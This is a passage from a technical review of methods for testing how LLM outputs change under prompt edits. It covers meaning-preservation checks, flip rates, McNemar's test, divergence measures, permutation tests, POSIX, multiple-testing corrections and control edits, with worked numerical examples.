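The problem is worse in long texts, where one word is a small part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about research grants that is more than 40 words long. Changing two words without reversing the meaning gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while inserting "not" gave 0.98.

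Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between their original and edited prompts, and take this as evidence that the edits preserved meaning. But in Frias's study, a drug instruction whose meaning had been reversed scored almost the same. The two studies used different embedding models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a high average is still weak evidence that edits preserved meaning.

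### Checking in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A clinic has 3 nurses" entails "A clinic has nurses", but the reverse doesn't hold. Checking entailment in both directions should therefore catch edits that add or remove information. Researchers run this check with small models trained to recognise entailment. These models are usually trained on statements, so it is less clear what their scores mean for questions, which are neither true nor false.

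Frias tried one of these models as a replacement for cosine similarity. It separated faithful from harmful rewrites with a score of 0.831 on the first set of texts but only 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session, so good results on one set don't guarantee good results on another. The second set had only 40 rewrites and the uncertainty is large (0.36 to 0.71), so the model may be somewhat better than guessing on the second set.

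*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined several checks on paraphrased benchmark questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program dropped any whose word overlap with the original was at least 80 percent of the shorter text. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information. Finally, an entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 that each version entailed the other.

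Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these checks on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset. The checks are a much better safeguard than a similarity cutoff alone. However, the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, and it was also one of the 13 models the study tested. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter validation with several judges did not change their conclusions. At 92 percent agreement, about one pair in twelve may still be flawed, which matters if the effect under study is only a few percentage points.

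### Edit distance and perturber

Edit distance can't establish meaning either, but it does show whether an edit changed the text at all, and by how much.

Tran uses it this way to evaluate perturber, the IBM tool that makes one edit per call. The tool offers 68 kinds of edit in 11 families. Edits made by ordinary code can be reproduced exactly with the same seed, but paraphrases and some other edits can't, because a language model makes them.

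Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning, three times per pair at temperature 0. The table shows how often it judged that they did.

| Kind of edit | Example | Same-meaning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | doubling some spaces | 1.00 |
| Word-level | typos, dropped minor words, split words | 0.74 |
| Average of all edits meant to preserve meaning | | 0.67 |
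| Average of edits that change the content | adding hidden instructions | 0.15 |

The low rate for content-changing edits shows that the judge didn't approve everything. The average of 0.67 is low partly because it includes edits that add an emotional appeal and edits that replace letters with symbols or look-alikes. The judge often treated an added appeal as a new message. People can usually still read text with replaced letters, but it may have confused the judge.

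A high same-meaning rate would mean little if the edits had barely changed the text, so Tran also reports edit distance. The median was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts did change.

Tran chose edit distance over embedding similarity because it is more independent of the judge. The rank correlation with the judge's verdicts was 0.57 for embedding similarity and −0.37 for edit distance (negative because larger edits received fewer "same" verdicts). Tran describes −0.37 as nearly unrelated, which understates the correlation. A high correlation is also not a fault in itself, since two good measures of meaning should agree. A stronger reason to use edit distance is that it measures the size of the change, which the judge's verdict does not.

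All 313 pairs come from six short input texts, so the rates for each kind of edit are illustrative rather than reliable estimates. The judge's verdicts also need checking. In one printed example, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question that begins "Why did the capital of France" (the rest is cut off for display), and the judge marked the two as having the same meaning.

### Why 99.8 percent and 74 percent can both be right

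Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check the edits in Brittlebench, their robustness test. Of 2,400 questions with typos, dropped minor words, merged words or split words, GPT-5 flagged only five in which the edit had damaged crucial information. That is a preservation rate of 99.8 percent, compared with 74 percent for word-level edits in perturber.

Most of the gap probably comes from the studies' different standards. Romanou and colleagues asked whether a question could still be answered in the same way, while Tran asked whether the meaning was the same. A badly misspelt question can meet the first standard because a reader can work out what it means. Brittlebench's default typo setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of an error, but the software doesn't change equations. The texts also differ in length. One damaged word is a large part of a short question such as "What is the capital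 of France", while a longer exam question often contains enough context for a reader to work out the word.

The judge in Brittlebench may also have been too lenient. Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 840 pairs with the same kinds of edit, and the judge agreed with them on 94 percent. If the judge passed almost every pair in this sample, as it did in the full set, then almost all the disagreements were over pairs where the experts found a problem and the judge didn't. The experts would then have found a problem in about 6 percent of the pairs, which would put the preservation rate nearer 94 percent than 99.8 percent, even under the answer standard.

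The five failures that the judge found involved words and symbols that express the logic of a question, such as "greater than", or the "of" and "to" that relate two quantities. A program could leave these words unchanged, along with numbers and names.

### Cancelling the side effects of a rewrite

Checks help a researcher reject bad edits, but a language model may introduce side effects into nearly every rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) accept imperfect rewrites in *RATE* and try to cancel the side effects. They want to measure how much one attribute of a chatbot's response, such as its tone, affects the score a reward model gives it. Developers use these scores in training.

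Suppose a curt response with several typos scores 1.0 (all scores here are invented). A language model rewrites it to be friendly but also corrects the typos, and the new version scores 1.8. The 0.8 difference combines the effects of friendliness and correct spelling. The researcher then has the model make the friendly version curt again. The typos don't return, and this version scores 1.3. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so the difference between them, 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5, is the effect of friendliness alone.

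In symbols, let f and c be what a friendly and a curt tone contribute to the score. Let s₀, s₁ and s₂ be what everything else contributes in the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite. Then

rewrite − original = (f − c) + (s₁ − s₀),

rewrite − rewrite of rewrite = (f − c) + (s₁ − s₂).

The last bracket disappears if s₁ and s₂ are equal on average. This requires that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model must be as likely to fix typos when making a text curt as when making it friendly. The contributions must also be additive, meaning that a typo lowers the score by as much in a friendly response as in a curt one. If the second rewrite polished the text further and this added 0.1 to the score, the true effect of friendliness in the example would be 0.6, not 0.5.

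Reber and colleagues tested RATE on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to start with a consonant, and rewrite the results to start with a vowel again. One review with typos in 30 percent of its words scored −7.6, and both its first and second rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

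In a second test, the researchers measured how a review's length affects a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The effect should be close to zero. Both methods gave estimates near zero, but as the researchers increased the share of long reviews that were positive, the single-rewrite estimate drifted and the two-rewrite RATE estimate did not. A third test, on how helpfulness affects a reward model's score, also gave more stable results with two rewrites than with one.

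These tests support the method where its assumptions are plausible. The vowel test was a favourable case because GPT-4o corrects typos in almost every rewrite, whatever its direction. The results don't show how large the error becomes when side effects differ by direction. Some attributes also don't suit some texts. When the rewriter had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes "so that they're always the same size", it wrote "annoyingly the same size".

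One could apply the same subtraction to a model's accuracy on rewritten prompts, but the second assumption, that the effects add up, is harder to meet there. A model that already solves 98 percent of the problems can gain at most two percentage points, however many improvements the rewrite makes.

### Editing only the relevant passage

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to prevent side effects instead of cancelling them. Their method, evidence-guided rewriting, starts with two responses to the same prompt that a reward model scored differently. A candidate explanation names a behaviour that may account for the difference in score, such as answering the question before giving any context.

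A language model first checks that the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other, and copies out the short passages that show this. The rewriting model receives these passages as the places to edit. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response and adds it to the lower-scoring one, with instructions to preserve everything else, including length, style and errors. If the behaviour affects the score, the higher score should fall and the lower one should rise.

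He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to compare this method with a direct instruction to add or remove the behaviour. Two language models rated the rewrites from 1 to 10, where a high score meant a small edit that changed only the behaviour.

| Method | Adding, GPT-5-mini | Removing, GPT-5-mini | Adding, GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
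| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

The quoted passages helped noticeably when the model had to remove a behaviour, but made little difference when it had to add one. This makes sense, because a model has to find every trace of a behaviour to remove it. GPT-5-mini rated rewrites it had written itself, so its ratings may be biased, but GPT-4.1-mini gave the same ranking. No people rated the rewrites, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the quoted passages from the benefit of first checking whether the behaviour applies.

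Even a small, local edit can change two things at once. In one published example, the edit was meant to add a question asking which type of wave the user meant. The original response ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the rewriting model replaced it with the clarifying question. The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but part of the gain may come from removing the irrelevant question. A second rewrite, as in RATE, could help separate the two effects. If it removed the clarifying question without restoring the one about the moon, the difference in score between the two rewrites would show the effect of the clarifying question alone.

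## How is a change in a model's output measured?

Once an edit has passed its checks, the researcher has to decide what counts as a change in the output. The usual choice is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 items right on the baseline prompts and 150 right on the variants. Accuracy is 75 percent both times, but the individual answers may look like this:

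| | Right on variant | Wrong on variant |
|---|---|---|
| Right on baseline | 125 | 25 |
| Wrong on baseline | 25 | 25 |

The edit turned 25 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right, and these 50 changes left accuracy the same. The flip rate, the share of items whose answer differs between baseline and variant, is at least 25 percent. It is higher if any of the 25 items answered wrongly both times changed from one wrong answer to another.

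In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured flip rate and accuracy in four small models. They changed the order of the answer options instead of the wording, but the measures work the same way. When GPT-4.1 mini answered 1,140 MMLU questions directly, its flip rate was 20.3 percent. When it first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched that answer to one of them, the flip rate fell to 12.6 percent, while accuracy barely changed (81.8 to 81.6 percent). In another condition, a program did the matching, so the order of the options could not matter. The flip rate was zero, but accuracy was only 46.7 percent, so a low flip rate is not evidence that the answers are correct.

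Flip rates from different studies are often not comparable, because the rate depends on how many variants of each item a study tests. Hanna and Feng count an item as flipped if any reordering gives a different answer. If each variant has an independent 10 percent chance of changing the answer, this rule gives a flip rate of 10 percent with one variant, 27 percent with three and 88 percent with twenty.

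A program also has to extract the answer from the model's reply, and sometimes it can't. Hanna and Feng count such replies as wrong when they calculate accuracy but leave them out of the flip rate. An edit that changes only the format of a reply can therefore lower accuracy without counting as a flip.

### Breaks against repairs

McNemar's test checks whether an edit breaks more answers than it repairs, or the reverse, by more than chance would explain. Let b be the number of breaks and c the number of repairs. If the edit favours neither direction, each of these b + c items is equally likely to be a break or a repair, so the counts are distributed like heads and tails in b + c fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

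*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 tasks. The new method solved 8 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 1 that the old one solved. The probability of at least 8 heads in 9 tosses of a fair coin is (9 + 1)/2⁹, and doubling it to allow for either direction gives p = 0.039. The 11 tasks on which the methods agreed don't affect the result.

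For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives as

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Researchers compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a study of edits to medical texts, recommends this approximation only when b + c is about 25 or more. When b is 8 and c is 1, it gives p = 0.02, half the exact value.

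A small change in a score can be convincing if few items changed. *FutureBench* (2026) tests how often models adopt a false answer from the context they receive. Under one alternative prompt, DeepSeek-V3 switched from resisting the false answer to adopting it on 22 items and switched the other way on 5. Over 902 items, that is a rise of only 1.9 percentage points, but p is 0.002. If 60 items had switched to adopting and 43 to resisting, the rise would have been the same, but p would have been about 0.11.

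McNemar's test compares how many answers change from right to wrong after a prompt edit with how many change from wrong to right, so it tests for a net change in accuracy rather than measuring stability. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) rightly warns that two sets of answers can each be 50 percent right without agreeing on any item, but it then treats p-values above 0.1 as evidence that a model's answers are stable. If 25 answers change from right to wrong and 25 change from wrong to right, the p-value is 1, the same as if no answers had changed. The flip rate therefore needs to be reported alongside the test.

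### From answers to probabilities

Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a prompt edit. At temperature 0 the model answers "yes" both times, so the flip rate is zero, even though "no" has become three times as likely.

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) registers such shifts. If P(k) is the probability of option k on the baseline prompt and Q(k) its probability on the variant, then

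KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × ln(P(k)/Q(k)).

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15) = 0.106 − 0.055 = 0.051 nats, or 0.073 bits with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. KL divergence depends on the order of the prompts, so going from 0.85 to 0.95 instead gives 0.070 nats. It has no upper limit and is infinite if the variant gives zero probability to an option that had a nonzero probability under the original prompt.

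Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Under M, the probability of "yes" is 0.90. The two KL terms are 0.017 and 0.012 nats, so their average, the JSD, is about 0.014 nats, or 0.021 bits. JSD reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the two distributions have no option in common.

Flips and divergences can rank two edits in opposite orders. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips, but KL is 0.0008 nats, about a sixtieth of its value in the first example. The flip matters to a user who sees only the final answer, but the divergence is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how strongly an edit affects the model. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, KL and JSD were far better than flip rate at detecting effects.

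Both divergences require the probabilities of the answer options, which the developers of some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide. The researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times, but this biases the measured divergence upward. A divergence can't be negative, so chance differences don't cancel out, and even two batches of answers to the same prompt will almost always show some divergence.

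Yang and colleagues also calculate two measures from the yes-or-no answers themselves. Let p(a,b) be the share of items with answer a before the edit and b after it, and let p(a) and q(b) be the overall shares of each answer before and after. Mutual information is

MI = Σ p(a,b) × ln(p(a,b) / (p(a) × q(b))),

and measures how well the first answer predicts the second. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two answers when "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0:

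φ = (p(1,1) × p(0,0) − p(1,0) × p(0,1)) / √(p(1) × p(0) × q(1) × q(0)).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of yes/no questions. The mutual information (MI) between its answers before and after an edit is 0.693 nats whether the edit changes none of the answers or reverses all of them, because in both cases the first answer perfectly predicts the second. The phi coefficient is 1 if none change and −1 if all are reversed. MI also depends on how one-sided the answers are. A model that says "yes" to 99 of 100 questions and never changes an answer has an MI of only 0.056 nats.

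### Direction as well as size

Neither KL nor JSD shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. If an edit can go in two opposite directions, such as changing a patient from male to female or from female to male, a regression can estimate the direction and size of its effect. The outcome is usually the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls by 1.21 when a probability drops from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues use the model

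Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the outcome for item i, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is whatever the swap doesn't explain.

Suppose two swaps to female change the log-odds by −1.2 and −0.6, and two swaps to male change them by +0.7 and −0.1. The estimate of β is the average of the four changes, with the signs reversed for the swaps to male: (−1.2 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.1)/4 = −0.6.

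This design removes any disturbance that is the same in both directions. If every swap lowered the log-odds by 0.3 just because the text had changed, the swaps to female would contribute −0.3 and the swaps to male +0.3, which would cancel out if there were equal numbers of each. Cancellation can also hide real effects. If femaleness raises the probability of treatment for one illness and lowers it for another, β may be close to zero even though the model reacts strongly to gender in both.

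Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described professors or nurses, and β for "professor" was about −0.5. A shift of −0.5 in log-odds lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.92 and one of 0.50 to 0.38, so it rarely changes the answer unless the model was nearly undecided.

### Comparing sets of free-text answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no short list of possible answers. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice, but an exact comparison treats them as different. Sampling noise also changes the wording from one answer to the next. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, address both problems with distribution-based perturbation analysis, which they revised in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025).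 The revised method has four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the baseline prompt and k answers to the variant.
2. Convert every answer to an embedding. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of baseline answers, then of each pair made up of one baseline answer and one variant answer. With k = 20, there are 190 pairs of the first kind and 400 of the second.
3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ, normally with JSD. This is the effect size, ω.
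4. Mix all 40 answers, deal them at random into two groups of 20, and calculate ω again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

If the edit has no effect, the real split of answers between the two prompts should look like a random one. If 4 of 999 shuffles give an ω at least as large as the real one, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Shuffling takes little compute because it needs no new answers from the model.

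The 2024 version shuffled the similarity scores instead of the answers. But the scores aren't independent, because each answer contributes to many of them. One odd baseline answer lowers 19 of the 190 scores within the baseline set and 20 of the 400 across the two sets. Shuffling the answers preserves this dependence, which is why Rauba and colleagues made the change.

Their main experiment put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four non-medical roles (comedian, child, robot from the future and conference reviewer) to change them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed a significant change at the 5 percent level in none of the 8 tests with medical roles and 5 of the 8 with non-medical roles. Seven smaller models showed a significant change in 7 of 28 tests with medical roles and 6 of 28 with non-medical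 roles.

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the results for individual models don't fit that conclusion well. Llama 3.1 8B met the expectations better than GPT-4 did, with three significant results for other roles and none for medical ones. Phi-3-mini showed no significant change for any role, including the comedian. It may have ignored the instruction, or its answers may vary so much that the "comedian" answers don't stand out. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

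The effect sizes are also hard to interpret on their own, because ω is not a percentage of change and is above zero even when an edit has no effect. GPT-4 had an ω of 0.22 for the doctor, which was not significant, and 0.28 for the reviewer, which was significant.

Another experiment used the test to compare models. The researchers edited patient records in ways that should not alter advice on heart disease, such as changing the name, and in ways that should, such as changing the cholesterol level enough to move the patient into another risk group. For each model, they calculated how often each kind of edit produced a significant change. The best model is the one that responds most often to important edits at a given rate of false alarms. This was Phi-3 at a false alarm rate of 1 percent and Mistral 7B at 5 percent.

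### How far the result depends on the embedding

Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with other embedding models and other ways of measuring the difference between the two collections of similarities. The table shows how many roles had a significant effect.

| Version of the test | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Ada embedding | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jasper, Stella or Kalm embedding | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
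| JSD | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Euclidean or Wasserstein distance | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Energy distance (all three versions) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Whether the effect of "Act as a doctor" is statistically significant depends on the choice of distance measure and embedding, although the paper's overview describes the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures. The ranking of the roles varies less. The child had the largest effect with all four embeddings, and the comedian came second with three of them.

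The more sensitive versions aren't necessarily wrong. A model playing a doctor may open its answers differently, and the test's null hypothesis is that nothing at all has changed. With enough samples, the test would reject that hypothesis for almost any edit. A significant result therefore shows only that some difference exists. Whether the difference matters depends on its size and on what the answers say.

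Embeddings can also miss differences that matter, such as the reversed drug instruction in the study by Frias. Word-overlap scores, which Rauba and colleagues also tried, change in response to harmless rewording.

### Which part of the answer changed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, propose comparing answers segment by segment, because a summary can keep most of its wording and still change a name, a number or the conclusion. They split each answer at punctuation marks and represent each segment by the average of the model's internal vectors for its tokens. The distance between a segment of one answer and a segment of the other is one minus the cosine similarity of their averages.

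The next step is to decide which segments belong together. An edit may cause the model to reorder its sentences or split one into two, so pairing first with first and second with second would fail. Li and colleagues use optimal transport, which gives the segments of each answer equal weight and finds the cheapest way to match the weights of one answer to those of the other. If T(u,v) is the weight that the solution assigns to a pair, the drift of segment u is

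d(u) = Σ T(u,v) × c(u,v), summed over v.

Suppose nine of ten segments match at a distance of 0.02 and the tenth, which contains the recommendation, at 0.40. The average distance is 0.058, which looks harmless, but listing the distance for each segment shows the large change in the tenth.

Li and colleagues developed this measure to train models rather than to audit them. During fine-tuning, the model processes the same reference summary after the clean article and after the edited one. The training penalises drift between the two, with extra weight on the segments that drift most. Because the summary is fixed, the drift reflects changes in the model's internal processing, not differences between two summaries that it wrote freely. The main results are scores for whole outputs, so they don't show how well the method finds the segment that changed.

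Averaging those scores can also hide changes in opposite directions. For BART-base, a small summarisation model, the paper reports that edits to news articles lowered a word-overlap score by an average of 0.12 percent. It lists changes of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.57 percent for the three kinds of edit, which average 0.26 percent. The average would be 0.12 percent if the first two changes were gains and the third a loss, so the gains probably partly offset the loss.

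### POSIX

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, combine several aspects of sensitivity in one number. They take N versions of a prompt with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. For every response, they calculate how probable it would have been under each of the other prompts. With Lⱼ as the number of tokens in response yⱼ, the sensitivity for one set of prompts is

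ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |ln(P(yⱼ|xᵢ) / P(yⱼ|xⱼ))|,

and POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets in a benchmark.

Suppose two prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85. Both responses are the single token "yes", and ψ = |ln(0.85/0.95)| = 0.11. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the responses differ, but ψ is only 0.04. Like KL, the index measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the response flips.

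Chatterjee and colleagues wanted the index to rise with more distinct responses, a more even spread among them, less similarity in meaning, and more variation in the probability of an unchanged response. They found that it correlates with all four as expected. However, a high score doesn't indicate which of the four caused it. A model can also score high for expressing the same answer in different words, and low for giving the same wrong answer every time, because the index doesn't take the correct answer into account.

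The calculation requires the model's probability for a response that the researcher supplies, as well as for the one the model is writing. This is straightforward if the model's weights are public, but impossible through a service that returns only text. The number of probabilities grows with the square of the number of prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues used the original prompt and 20 variants for each kind of edit, which required 21 × 21 = 441 probabilities for every item.

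The tests covered eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, changing the prompt's layout had by far the largest effect on all eight. Llama 2 7B scored 1.12 for layout, 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. Since the scale is logarithmic, a score of 1.12 means that switching layouts typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of about three per token. Part of this effect may come from changes in how the model writes its answer rather than in which option it picks. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect in most of the models.

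Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the layout score from 1.12 to 0.51 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.22 to 0.20 for Mistral 7B. Further examples made little difference. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive.

### Repeats, variants and items

A researcher with a fixed budget can run each prompt more often, write more variants of each item, or add more items. Running each prompt more often reduces sampling noise. It takes about 140 answers to each prompt to distinguish probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 from sampled answers alone, with an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level. More variants reduce the influence of any one wording, but only more items make the result more representative of the questions the researcher cares about.

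Suppose there are n items with v variants each and r repeats of each variant. The standard error of an average effect is then roughly

√(A/n + B/(nv) + C/(nvr)),

where A is the variance of the true effect between items, B the variance between variants of an item, and C the variance between repeats. With invented values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.10, testing 100 items with one variant and one repeat gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Ten repeats of each prompt reduce it to 2.6 points. Spending the same number of model runs on 1,000 items, with one repeat each, reduces it to 1.3. Repeats and variants can't reduce the first term at all.

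The number of items that change also limits what McNemar's test can detect. If an edit makes two correct answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrects, the test needs about 70 changed items for an 80 percent chance of detecting the imbalance. If the edit changes 10 percent of the answers, the test set needs about 700 items.

Counting answers can overstate the sample size. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* evaluates 22,140 programs, but they come from testing five models under 27 prompt conditions on the same 164 problems. An unusual problem therefore affects all 135 programs written for it.

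The bootstrap accounts for this if the researcher resamples whole items. The researcher draws as many items as the original set has, at random and with replacement, keeps all the variants and repeats of each, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form a 95 percent confidence interval. Hanna and Feng resampled their questions 10,000 times, and the interval for GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate of 12.6 percent ran from 10.7 to 14.6 percent. Resampling single answers would make the intervals too narrow. If each item had 20 variants that all behaved alike, they would be too narrow by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

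### Many tests at once

At a significance level of 5 percent, an edit with no effect will appear significant in about one test in twenty. Studies of prompt edits test each edit across several models, tasks and measures, so false positives accumulate quickly. With 72 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 97.5 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of 12 tests, so a result was significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Hanna and Feng used Holm's method, which is less strict but also limits the chance of getting at least one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If three tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015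 and 0.03, the first two are significant under Bonferroni and all three are significant under Holm.

Another solution is to choose one main test in advance. *FutureBench* names a single comparison for the model o4-mini as its primary test and labels all the others exploratory, without correcting their p-values for multiple testing. The p-value of 0.002 for DeepSeek-V3 comes from one of these exploratory comparisons, so it is more a reason to run a follow-up test than a finding.

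Correcting for multiple tests would remove most of the significant results in Rauba and colleagues' role experiment, which ran 72 tests (eight roles on nine models). Eighteen were significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the effects are probably real. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0007. Only two results, the comedian in GPT-4 and in Llama 3.1 8B, have p-values below 0.001, so at most two of the eighteen would remain significant. Rauba and colleagues recommend such a correction when testing many edits, and note that sampling more answers can restore the lost sensitivity. By their formula, 72 tests require about 2.3 times as many answers per prompt as a single test.

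## What should the effect of an edit be compared with?

A statistical test can show that a model's answers changed after an edit, but not which part of the edit was responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues illustrate this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about patients. They chose questions in which the patient's gender is medically irrelevant, then swapped every gendered word, such as "he" for "she". An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of the questions.

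When Yang and colleagues reworded one sentence per question and left the gender unchanged, the model changed its answer on 14.1 percent of questions. Changing the gender gave a result that differed by about seven questions, which chance easily explains (p = 0.27). Without this comparison, the gender result would seem to show that the model diagnoses men and women differently.

The result for a larger, 70-billion-parameter model is less clear. The model changed 7.4 percent of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0 percent after rewording. The p-value is 0.038 for this difference and 0.016 for Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Neither would remain significant after correction for the four tests in this experiment (two models and two measures), so the larger model may or may not have a small gender effect. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller model's figures.

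### Two changes in one edit

Every edit changes both a factor, such as the patient's gender, and the words that express it. Replacing "man" with "woman" also gives the model a different token, with a different frequency and different associations with the words around it. The researcher sees only the combined effect. Yang and colleagues call this the attribution problem.

The edit breaks a condition from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. The condition, called treatment variation irrelevance, is that all versions of a treatment must have the same effect on the outcome. Losing ten kilograms, for example, has no single effect on a person's health, because it matters whether the cause was exercise or illness. Gender in a prompt also has several versions, since a researcher can write "Patient gender: female", change the pronouns or change the patient's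 name. If these edits give different results, gender has no single effect on the model's answer.

One remedy is to define the treatment so narrowly that the remaining versions no longer differ. This is hard with prompts, because any value has to be expressed in some particular wording. Another is to test many versions and check that the effect is stable. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) do something like this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage. They signal race and gender with 40 pairs of names, five for each combination, so that the result doesn't depend on a single name. A third remedy, which Yang and colleagues choose, is to accept that the effect is an average over particular wordings and test whether it exceeds the effect of a control edit.

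### What each control removes

| Control | What it accounts for | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the baseline prompt | sampling noise | any effect of the new wording |
| Sharing random draws between prompts | sampling noise, pair by pair | any effect of the new wording |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | the effect of a small, fixed addition | the effect of larger changes |
| Making a random edit of the same size | the effect of disturbing the text | damage that only random words cause |
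| Changing an irrelevant detail | the effect of varying a detail | wording specific to the tested factor |
| Paraphrasing the same share of tokens | the effect of rewording that much text | differences in which words change |

Repeating the baseline prompt is the least demanding control. If two runs of the unedited clinic problem disagree 18 percent of the time, then an edited version that disagrees with the baseline 18 percent of the time is no evidence that the edit had an effect.

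Sharing random draws removes this noise from each comparison instead of estimating it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes a way to do this. For every token it might choose next, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is as likely to be picked as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in a list of numbers that the researcher can save and reuse.

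Suppose the model gives "120" a probability of 0.9 and "24" a probability of 0.1 on the baseline prompt, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a variant. The random draws are 0.3 for "120" and 1.9 for "24". On the baseline prompt, the totals are ln 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.19 for "120" and ln 0.1 + 1.9 = −0.40 for "24", so the answer is "120". On the variant, they are ln 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 and ln 0.4 + 1.9 = 0.98, so the answer is "24". The edit caused this change, since both prompts used the same draws.

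Over many such pairs, the answers would differ 30 percent of the time, which equals the fall in the probability of "120". With separate draws they would differ 42 percent of the time, and the researcher would have to work out how much of that was noise. If the edit did not change the probabilities, answers from shared draws would never differ.

Ravfogel and colleagues developed the method for changes made inside a model rather than to its prompt. They can also take a text a model has already written, infer random draws that would have produced it, and use those draws to generate what the altered model would have written. Using the method, they found that interventions aimed at one concept had side effects. For instance, changes meant to affect gender altered unrelated completions.

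The method has limits. Other ways of sampling give the same probabilities but pair the answers differently, so the choice of the Gumbel distribution is partly a convention. In long answers, once the two answers differ by a word, the draws for later tokens apply to different sentences. The researcher also needs control over the sampling, which most commercial services don't offer.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared draws to compare different models. This reached the same conclusions as independent sampling with up to 75 percent fewer samples. But when a judge picks the better of two answers, shared draws can rank three or more models differently than independent draws do, even with unlimited samples. This is because sharing draws changes which answers the judge sees side by side, though not how often each model gives each answer.

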